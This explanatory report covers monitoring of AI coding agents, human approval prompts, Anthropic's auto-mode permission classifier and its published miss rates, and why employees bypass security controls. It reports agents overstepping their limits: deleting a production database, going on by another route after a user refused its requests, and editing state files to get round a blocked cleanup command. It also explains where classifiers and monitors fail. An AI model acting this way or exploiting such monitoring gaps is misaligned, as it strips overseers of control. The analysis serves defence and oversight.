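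OpenAI reports far fewer alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it monitored tens of millions of sessions of its own coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is weak evidence that the monitor missed little, because employees are likely to report the cases that are easiest to see.

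### Alerts that stop an action and alerts read later

A monitor can hold an action until it has checked it, or let the action run and raise an alert afterwards. If 1,000 employees share the million calls in the example, a monitor that blocks whatever it flags will interrupt each of them five times a day with false alarms. If it only raises alerts, analysts handle the false alarms and employees aren't interrupted, but the nine harmful calls go through.

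Companies can easily end up with monitoring that records threats without blocking them, even if they didn't intend to. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), a consultant's guide to Microsoft's security software, notes that the default rule for agents only records what it finds, and recommends adding one that blocks. Defender can inspect each tool call before it runs for agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents. It can also block the actions of some coding agents on laptops. That feature is still in testing, and Scalzi advises trying it on a few machines first.

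Checks that run before an action also have to be quick. Fixed rules take milliseconds, but ADR's second stage took an average of 29.7 seconds per task, far too long to repeat before every call. The most careful analysis therefore tends to come after the action.

Some harms are over before monitoring reports them. An hourly scan would have reported both the nine-second deletion at PocketOS and the three-minute copying of Cloudflare's support cases too late to stop them. How much a late alert helps depends on the harm. A company can restore deleted data if it has a backup, and it can replace an exposed key before anyone uses it, but it cannot take back copied records.

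Alerts that come after the fact work best against slow harms. The Drift thief first logged in to Cloudflare's system from an address that Drift never used, five days before copying the cases, so an alert read the next morning would have been early enough. A scan also has many chances to find an unapproved agent that runs every week.

Memory poisoning is also slow, but it is much harder to catch because neither the planting nor the payout looks unusual on its own, as in Chu's refund example. ADR examines one session at a time, and the two steps happen in different sessions. A log of what the agent read, including its own old notes, would at least let an investigator connect them afterwards.

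### What recording prompts costs staff

The records that make monitoring useful are also the most intrusive. An employee's prompts to an agent may include a complaint about a manager, a medical question or a half-finished idea. Uber keeps ADR's records for 13 months. It removes credentials from them where it can and lets only security staff read them, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before launch. Uber also found that many credentials end up in agent sessions, which makes a store of prompts worth stealing.

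Microsoft's product has an option to collect parts of prompts. Scalzi recommends turning it on and adds, apparently with some doubt, that Microsoft says it redacts sensitive information.

Agent Detector avoids most of this by never reading prompts or files, so it can identify an agent but not what the agent did. It also shows the user a notice to acknowledge, which its developers chose as an alternative to blocking. Its hourly findings still add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent.

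As Canale and Soulis read European law, an employer would normally justify monitoring by its legitimate interest in protecting its systems. Staff consent is a poor basis because employees are rarely free to refuse. They also say the employer must collect no more than it needs and tell staff what it collects, and should expect to have to do a formal privacy risk assessment. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult its works council before it introduces any means of monitoring staff activity.

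## Do people check the actions they are asked to approve?

Most of the monitoring a company can afford detects harm after it has happened, whereas an approval prompt stops an action from running until a person allows it. Wang and colleagues found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They note that a single request to a coding agent, such as reorganizing a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts.

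Approval prompts often give people little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, whose user had asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched the file to confirm the change. The user could allow the script and tell Codex not to ask again about the editing command. Choosing this option could also have let Codex edit other files later without showing the user anything.

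### How users avoid the prompts

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic. Until August 2026, Claude Code on most plans asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Users could reduce the prompts by clicking "don't ask again" on one or by writing an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets one kind of command run without approval. They could also turn off all prompts by starting the agent in bypass mode, which programmers often call YOLO mode.

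Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. A narrow rule, such as one for a program that formats code, does little harm. But 5 percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is just as permissive because a script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic does not make clear whether these two percentages refer to all users or only to those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule has given the agent such broad permission; in the second, about a quarter of all users have.

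Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The 62 percent figure includes both users who once waived the prompt for a harmless command and users who never see a prompt. The 25 percent figure better indicates how much work goes unchecked, though heavy users contribute more sessions. Some of those sessions may also have run in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, where bypass mode is a reasonable choice.

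According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot turn on bypass mode, and a project that tries this starts in manual mode instead. An attacker therefore cannot turn on bypass mode by planting such a file in shared code, but a developer can still do so with a start-up option.

### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic attributes much of this high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after seeing many prompts.

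A high approval rate alone does not show that people approve requests without checking them. If 99 percent of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99 percent of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but notes that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that users do read plans. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another design or want a smaller change, so comparing this rate with the 3 percent of permission requests they reject does not measure how alert they are to danger. A better test is to put a dangerous request among ordinary ones and count how many people stop it.

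### One dangerous command among the ordinary ones

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

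Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) stopped the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the permission classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a human. The classifier blocked 937 (89.0 percent). Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
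|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A company that required both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Human review would have added 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's rate and required people to answer every prompt.

The testers stopped 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it caught. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have stopped about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize, so a human reviewer may add less than a company would expect from an independent second check. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and a few deceptive ones could account for much of this pattern.

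Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is the study's most direct evidence of approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to plant each command. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers would have stopped about 180 commands instead of 143 if they had all done as well as those at the start of a session. A shorter queue of similar prompts would therefore not have solved the problem.

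### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic designed and commissioned the test, sells the product that performed better, and was about to make auto mode the default. Because it also built the classifier, its idea of danger shaped both the classifier and the test. Commands that everyone would call dangerous are the easiest kind for a classifier to recognize. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so it does not show how often the classifier would have blocked the testers' ordinary work.

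The testers had no code, data or job at risk. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, and wanted to finish the task. Developers would probably take more care with their own company's systems, but people also often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Even if real stakes had made people four times as likely to stop the command, they would have stopped it about 54 percent of the time, still well below the classifier's 89 percent. The lack of real stakes is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the exact figures may not carry over to real work.

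Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that let the company use their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode will look safer than it is if the safety systems flag harmless auto-mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones.

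These findings have little outside confirmation. Willison (2026) asked for more independent evidence in response to the Trajectory Labs injection results in the same post, and the tester study needs it just as much. Anthropic's data also cover only Claude Code, but in October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on individual and team plans, where many users are not programmers.

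### What developers say about their own habits

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

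These answers are consistent with the 13.6 percent, because most people overrate their own attention and can read a request carefully without recognizing that it is dangerous. The survey recruited volunteers through contacts, social media and online forums, so it may overrepresent people with strong views about permissions.

In interviews, developers gave reasons for these lapses. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. A third said they gave up reading the output when a delivery was due in three hours. A developer who normally checks requests properly might therefore approve them unread before a deadline.

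The objection that the testers had too little at stake has some support. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6 percent of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 30.8 percent were more careful at work than on personal projects. But 61.7 percent also said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, which is hard to ensure if they skim the requests. After one interviewed developer refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

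Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may be no more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both habits. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. Reviewing the finished code will not show that the agent read a password file or deleted a database while writing it.

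Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This does not show that awareness makes people careless, because the adjustment may not capture everything that distinguishes heavy users. Still, the result gives a company little reason to expect that warning staff about incidents will make them read prompts. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

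These are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many of which appeared rushed, duplicated or incomplete.

### Rules written in advance

If people judge badly in the moment, they might do better by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and calendar tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

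One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model allows some and asks about others | Rules written in advance |
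|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6 percent | 53.9 percent | 39.6 percent |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Those rules prompted them to review 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

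Some of these choices are hard to explain as caution. Participants approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", although a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach. However, they could not have known that no later task would need the information.

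In the middle group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions for every participant, but participants still approved 46 percent of them. A company that buys an accurate detector could lose nearly half of its benefit by letting users override it with one click.

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the group with written rules and the group that approved every action was statistically reliable. Yan added later participants only to the rules group, so the assignment was not fully random, although the participants recruited before that gave a similar result. The task lasted minutes, and participants lost nothing if it went wrong. Some of the overreach was mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people who approved every action allowed. The groups also differed in several ways at once, so the study does not show why people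 with rules said yes more often when asked.

Yan's participants blocked overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. One possible reason is that Yan's participants read plain sentences that named the amount, the recipient or the data, while Anthropic's testers read commands. Another is that people may look harder when they have recently found something to refuse. Overreach made up more than a third of the requests in Yan's study, whereas each of Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in a long session. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm either explanation, but companies can easily try plain descriptions.

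### File damage after automatic approval

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent of the losses were partly or wholly permanent.

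Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. Some reports had both problems. In one case, the agent asked permission to run a set-up script, and approving this routine request also authorized whatever code the script contained. In another, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

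The 80 reports involving bypass mode make up 28 percent of the total, close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that start in that mode, so on their face they do not show that such sessions go wrong more often than others. The comparison is loose, because the reports cover 13 products and reporters may not always mention which mode they used. The other 72 percent cannot be attributed to prompts either. The agents' built-in protections contributed to 218 reports and the models' own mistakes to 168, with many reports counted under several causes.

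### Why the classifier's miss rates differ

Auto mode runs actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without sending them to the classifier. It also skips the classifier for edits inside the project folder, because programmers can usually reverse those with version control, software that keeps earlier copies. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. A persuasive excuse from the agent or text planted in a web page therefore does not reach the classifier directly.

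The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reconsiders anything it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent and the full process 0.4 percent. But on a set of real cases of overreach, reconsidering raised the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a control lets through, from 6.6 to 17 percent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach, and it must ask the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

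Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at an error rate of 0.4 percent per tool call, wrong blocks alone would produce that figure if sessions averaged 26 calls. We therefore can't tell from the figure how many of Gusto's blocks prevented harm.

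Published miss rates for the classifier run from under 6 to over 80 percent:

| Test | Miss rate | What the classifier had to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach by Anthropic's own agents, 52 actions | 17 percent | Actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later |
| Invented data leaks, 1,000 attempts | 5.7 percent | Secrets or code on their way to outside addresses, often disguised |
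| The tester study, 1,053 commands | 11 percent | Clearly dangerous commands |
| Apollo Research's attacks | 12 percent, then 7 percent after changes | Attacks inserted into real coding sessions to defeat the classifier |
| AmPermBench, 253 actions | 81 percent | Harmful actions under deliberately vague requests |

The 17, 11 and 7 percent figures come from tests on different material, and probably on different versions of the classifier, so they do not form a trend. The 17 percent is about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Those 52 actions also include some that employees had refused. Because people had already caught those cases, the set cannot show whether the classifier beats human review.

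Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provided the only before-and-after comparison on the same attacks. It shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which changed the classifier, and then tested the new version on others it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12 percent of the withheld attacks, the new one would miss about 8 percent. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 percent as the rate on real traffic, because Apollo wrote the attacks to find weaknesses.

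The 81 percent comes from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 requests for software operations work. In each request the user's goal was clear but the target, the possible damage or the risk was not, so the agent had to choose for itself what to change. The classifier did not check 36.8 percent of the resulting actions because they were edits inside the project folder. For example, when the usual command for cleaning up old material was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state.

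Even on the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the rest. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they built their requests to be hard. Their test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic reported its changes after Apollo's attacks, so the current classifier may do better.

Anthropic's account of its own misses points to the same weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. So far, changes to the classifier's instructions have not fixed this without causing more problems than they solved.

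### Questions that people can answer

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay in the loop because a model cannot recover information that the user never gave. They add that an attacker who can deceive the agent may also be able to deceive a model that checks it. As evidence, they report finding no product, as of April 2026, that relied on a model to compare actions with the user's intent. Claude Code already did so that month, when Ji and colleagues published their test of it. But AmPermBench supports the underlying argument. If the user says only "clean up the old branches", for example, somebody has to find out which branches the user means.

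The tester study suggests that prompting users to approve every command is a poor way to find out what they want. An agent could instead ask about a vague request before starting work, while the user still has the task in mind. Users do push back on plans, but a plan cannot cover everything. The PocketOS agent deleted the database after hitting a problem that nobody had planned for.

Another approach is to let the agent act and have the user review the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a login key, because nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents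 succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less from the user. YoloFS protects only files, so it could not have restored a database that an agent deleted at a hosting company, and it cannot recall a sent email. Sandboxes also reduce approval requests, by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. That advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers stopped one dangerous command in seven. It makes more sense for an engineer who knows the system, faces a few serious requests a week and would have to repair any damage, but none of these studies tested such a person.

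The retailer could treat its clerk in the same way. If the agent can issue refunds of up to $50 on its own, the clerk sees only larger refunds and a few unusual cases. The testers' results at the start of their sessions suggest that a short queue would not be enough. The screen should also show the customer's order, the amount already refunded and the account that will receive the money, in plain words, so the clerk does not have to work them out from a tool call.

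## Why do employees work around security rules?

Since the 1990s, researchers have been asking employees why they work around security controls. Their studies mostly concern passwords, logins and file transfers. None covers AI tools, but the delays and interruptions that employees complained about closely resemble those caused by approval prompts and slow software reviews.

### Rules that clash with the work

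In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) traced much of users' insecure password behaviour to the security rules, while security departments tended to blame careless users. The study drew on 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of one technology company and the rest from users around the world, followed by interviews with 30 people at that company and a construction firm. One employee said he wrote his password down because the company made him change it every month. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

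Some rules also did not fit the way people worked. The technology company gave individual passwords to people who worked in groups and wanted shared ones. In the construction firm, a department gave staff group passwords for personal material such as email, and the staff rejected those just as firmly.

Hospitals provide more drastic examples. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues observed and interviewed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security experts and IT staff. They saw whole units sharing a password taped to a medical device, and emergency supply rooms with the lock code written on the door. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they stepped away. At another, the most junior member of a team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. A physician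 whose dictation system timed out after five minutes estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging back in.

That estimate comes from one person, and Koppel and colleagues do not count how often each workaround occurred, although they call workarounds the norm. They also describe incidents that the login rules were meant to prevent. A technician used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports, and doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a colleague's session was still open.

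### People who break the rule and still try to be secure

Most people who bypass a control still seem to care about security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyses 118 interviews, each lasting about 50 minutes, with junior and middle-ranking staff at a multinational company's US and UK sites. It uses the term shadow security for the measures staff devise without the security department's knowledge when they think they cannot follow the official rule and get their work done. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Thirty-seven people wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and took some care to protect the paper. Such measures may be weaker than staff believe. For example, deleted files can often be recovered.

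Slow IT support and access procedures were a common reason for workarounds. Thirty-eight people said these sometimes forced them to find their own solutions, and 13 described staff using colleagues' logins while they waited. In one team, a new member used other people's accounts for about four months and got access to the systems only when he was about to leave. Such delays are the closest parallel in these studies to an employee waiting for the company to approve an AI tool.

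The interviewees were volunteers who answered a company newsletter and received about $40 each, so the counts do not measure how common this behavior is among employees in general. The interviewers also asked about policies rather than infractions, which probably lowered the counts.

### The compliance budget

An employee may follow ten security rules and break an eleventh that is no harder than the others. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) attributes this to a limit on the effort a person will put into security, which it calls the compliance budget. The paper is based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies, whose reasons for following or not following security policies concerned the burdens and benefits to themselves and those they perceived for the organization. Kirlappos's doctoral thesis (2016) stresses that the effort adds up across every password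 change and blocked website, and that people will put in less of it when a deadline is near.

Besides taking up time, security rules can burden employees in other ways. Kirlappos cites a classification that includes losing a convenience such as working from home, losing colleagues' trust and looking paranoid. Somebody who refuses to lend a colleague a login may mainly lose goodwill. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the compliance budget, the burden a person perceives matters more than the measurable burden. This makes the budget hard to use for prediction. Seventeen interviews can show that people run out of patience, but not after how many hours.

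### Why ignoring advice can be rational

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) reached a similar conclusion by arithmetic rather than interviews. Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, considered the security advice given to ordinary internet users. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes each user more than about one second a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it stops the attack completely.

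He applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. He estimated US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults. At the minimum wage, that is worth less than three minutes of each person's time a year. Banks usually refunded victims, so customers themselves saved almost nothing by being careful.

Herley's claim that precautions cost more than the attacks they prevent does not transfer easily to companies. It depends on the losses being small, and his figures are from 2009. A leak of a customer database could cost a company far more than the staff time needed to prevent it. But his other claim, that somebody else bears the loss, fits employees well. A rule can therefore be worthwhile for the company but not for the individual employees who have to follow it.

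### A worked example

These accounts suggest a common model. A person complies while

C < p × S

where C is the cost of complying in time and lost output, p is the chance of getting caught, and S is the personal cost of the penalty, measured in the same units as C.

Suppose a marketing employee at the retailer finds an AI tool that saves three hours a week, but the company takes six weeks to review new tools. The employee would lose 18 hours by waiting. If there is a 2 percent chance that anyone will notice the employee using the tool without approval, and the likely result is a mild reprimand that feels about as bad as losing five hours, the expected penalty is equivalent to losing six minutes, far less than the 18 hours lost by waiting.

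If the unreviewed tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking customer records, at a cost of $2 million, the company's expected loss is $2,000. The 18 hours are worth $900 at $50 an hour, so the company is better off if the employee waits. But the employee will not pay for a leak, and would still be comparing 18 hours with six minutes if the possible leak cost $20 million. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests. Kirlappos argues that managers may care about both output and security while judging employees on output alone.

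The review is not always worth the delay, either. If the chance of a leak were 1 in 10,000, the company's expected loss would be $200, less than the cost of making the employee wait.

The model predicts that faster review, better approved tools, more detection and heavier penalties should each reduce workarounds. With the same invented figures, the changes look like this:

| Change | Cost of waiting | Expected penalty |
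|---|---|---|
| None | 18 hours | 6 minutes |
| Review takes one week | 3 hours | 6 minutes |
| An approved tool already saves two of the three hours | 6 hours | 6 minutes |
| Chance of detection rises to 50 percent | 18 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Penalty is ten times as heavy | 18 hours | 1 hour |
| Detection at 50 percent and the heavier penalty | 18 hours | 25 hours |

Only the last row changes the decision. Taken literally, the model implies that an employee facing a mild reprimand would break any rule that took more than six minutes to follow, which is plainly false. In the multinational, 108 of the 118 interviewees said they took active steps to protect information, and 15 showed some concern for security even where they knew of no rule. People may overstate how careful they are in interviews, but fear of a reprimand is unlikely to explain all of this concern for security.

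The compliance budget adds an employee's willingness to spend some effort for the company's sake to this calculation. Suppose the employee would give up four hours for security, with or without a penalty (this figure, like the others, is invented). The employee would then wait for a one-week review, which uses three of those hours, but a 50 percent chance of detection would still not make anyone wait six weeks. An employee who has already spent the four hours on other rules would not wait even a week.

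The possible loss to the company therefore does affect employees' behaviour, but they act on their own estimate of it, which can be badly wrong. Adams and Sasse found that without guidance, users treated personnel files and email as sensitive but often thought customer databases and financial data mattered less.

### Which predictions have evidence

Plenty of evidence suggests that people work around security rules less when following them takes less time and effort, but it is indirect. People name slow systems as the reason they break rules, and 19 of the interviewees at the multinational said they behaved securely because it took little effort or was part of another process. One mentioned a new office with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out because somebody else might sit there the next day. None of these studies shortened a procedure and counted workarounds before and after.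 Adams and Sasse report that the technology company decided to introduce a single login for people with many passwords, but they give no results. Sasse also co-wrote three of the five studies, so the studies are not fully independent of one another.

The case for better approved tools rests mostly on expert advice. In *Spotlight on shadow IT* (2023), Simon B of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes that staff who use unapproved devices and services are rarely malicious and are usually struggling to do a task with the approved ones. He recommends finding out what they need and providing a supported service for it. The employee with the unencrypted memory stick is a small example. He said he had not been given an encrypted one, which he might have used.

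Kirlappos cites research by Herath and Rao that found that people complied slightly more when they thought they were likely to be caught. However, monitoring can only deter people who know about it, and most of the users Adams and Sasse interviewed had never considered that the company might track what they did. The only one who had considered it used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong, which made the records less reliable.

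Penalties have the weakest support. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that sanctions do not deter when nobody enforces them, and that enforcing them would mean disciplining an unmanageable number of people. Simon B advises against reprimanding staff because their colleagues will then hide what they do. This objection fits the model. If a penalty ten times as heavy makes people so secretive that the chance of detection falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the expected penalty is still six minutes. But these arguments come from people who favour working with staff, and they do not rule out that a serious penalty with near-certain detection would work. The hospital cases cannot test this, because workarounds there usually went unnoticed as well as unpunished.

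### When nobody is calculating

A person who does not know a rule cannot weigh the consequences of breaking it. One employee in Adams and Sasse's study thought a wife's maiden name would make a safe password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. At the multinational, 62 people said the company communicated too little about security. A clear explanation might help these people more than a faster procedure or a heavier penalty.

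Employees often get their explanation of security rules from managers. Fifty-seven of the interviewees learned about security by talking to their manager or colleagues, yet none of the three managers in the study had received any security training. Kirlappos and colleagues also found that managers tolerated shadow security because they too put output first. One employee who struggled with blocked files described "the first trick that was taught to me", which was to ask senders to change the file's extension so that it would get through the filter. Koppel and colleagues report that hospitals often teach workarounds as correct practice, and that one software vendor handed out stickers for users to write their username and password on and put on their monitors.

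The junior clinician pressing the space bar is probably not estimating the odds of a reprimand. This behavior could still fit the model if a manager's approval cuts the expected penalty to nothing. The remedy would then be to change what managers permit, since staff would give little weight to a security department warning that contradicted their manager's instruction.

Colleagues can also encourage people to follow the rules. Twenty people at the multinational said that colleagues' reminders or reactions made them behave more securely. One had a teammate who swapped the mouse buttons and turned the display upside down whenever somebody left a screen unlocked. The penalty was mild, but it came almost every time and within minutes, and the interviewee had got used to locking the screen.

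It is harder to tell whether employees work around rules out of habit or calculation. Koppel and colleagues cite observations of clinicians who left their sessions open for the next person as a professional courtesy, even during security training. Adams and Sasse describe how people who have to get round one password rule come to see all such rules as pointless. If employees bypass a rule only because it is a burden, they should comply once the company removes the burden. But those who have stopped taking the rules seriously may carry on as before. Neither study followed people for long enough after a rule improved to find out.

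## Does restricting AI tools push staff to unapproved ones?

Critics of strict AI policies often argue that employees already use unapproved tools, that restrictions drove them to it, and that a good approved tool would bring them back. Even if the first claim is true, staff might use these tools mainly because they are free and on every phone, in which case looser rules would change little. And if restrictions did start the behaviour, staff might still keep their old habits after the company offers something better.

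### How common unapproved use is

Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58 percent of employees regularly used AI at work. Of these, 70 percent reported using free public tools and 42 percent reported using tools from their employer. In the same study, 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it.

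The 44 percent figure measures policy violations, which are not the same as use of unapproved tools. An employee who pastes a customer's medical details into an approved assistant may break the policy, while one who uses a free chatbot at a company with no AI policy does not. The figure also counts a single lapse the same as a daily habit. The 61 percent may include people who hid their AI use from a manager to take full credit for a report, rather than to get around security controls.

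Canale and Soulis also cite a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. It found that 75 percent of knowledge workers used generative AI at work, and that 78 percent of AI users brought their own tools. Microsoft sells Copilot to companies, so it benefits from a high figure for staff bringing their own tools. Those staff were also not necessarily breaking a rule, because their employers may not have had an AI policy.

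Employees were bypassing their IT departments long before chatbots. According to press reports of a Gartner forecast, 41 percent of employees in 2022 acquired, modified or created technology outside the IT department's view, and ChatGPT didn't appear until November of that year. A company that finds 40 percent of its staff using unapproved AI may therefore be seeing a continuation of this habit rather than a reaction to its AI policy.

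These surveys are strong evidence that unapproved use is common, although the exact share depends on how the question is worded. The percentages do not compare employers with strict rules to those with loose ones, so they cannot show what causes unapproved use.

### Interviews at 27 infrastructure operators

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked organizations directly about causes. They interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian operators of critical infrastructure, of which ten were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Most participants were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and AI teams. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work.

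At 26 of the 27 operators, interviewees described shadow AI as widespread. One interviewee estimated that 80 or 90 percent of people used it. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft and summarize documents, look up regulations or prepare presentations, and some used them to write code. Users included office workers, field staff, managers and system administrators, and one interviewee admitted preparing a technical report this way.

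The interviewees blamed the company's own controls and budgets for some of this:

- Approved tools arrived late, and deadlines did not wait for them. Some operators plan their spending in four- or five-year regulatory cycles, so a tool that nobody foresaw has no budget.
- Some approved tools reached only part of the staff or could not handle the data people needed to work with.
- Old and poorly connected databases made internal information hard to use, and an outside chatbot looked more capable.

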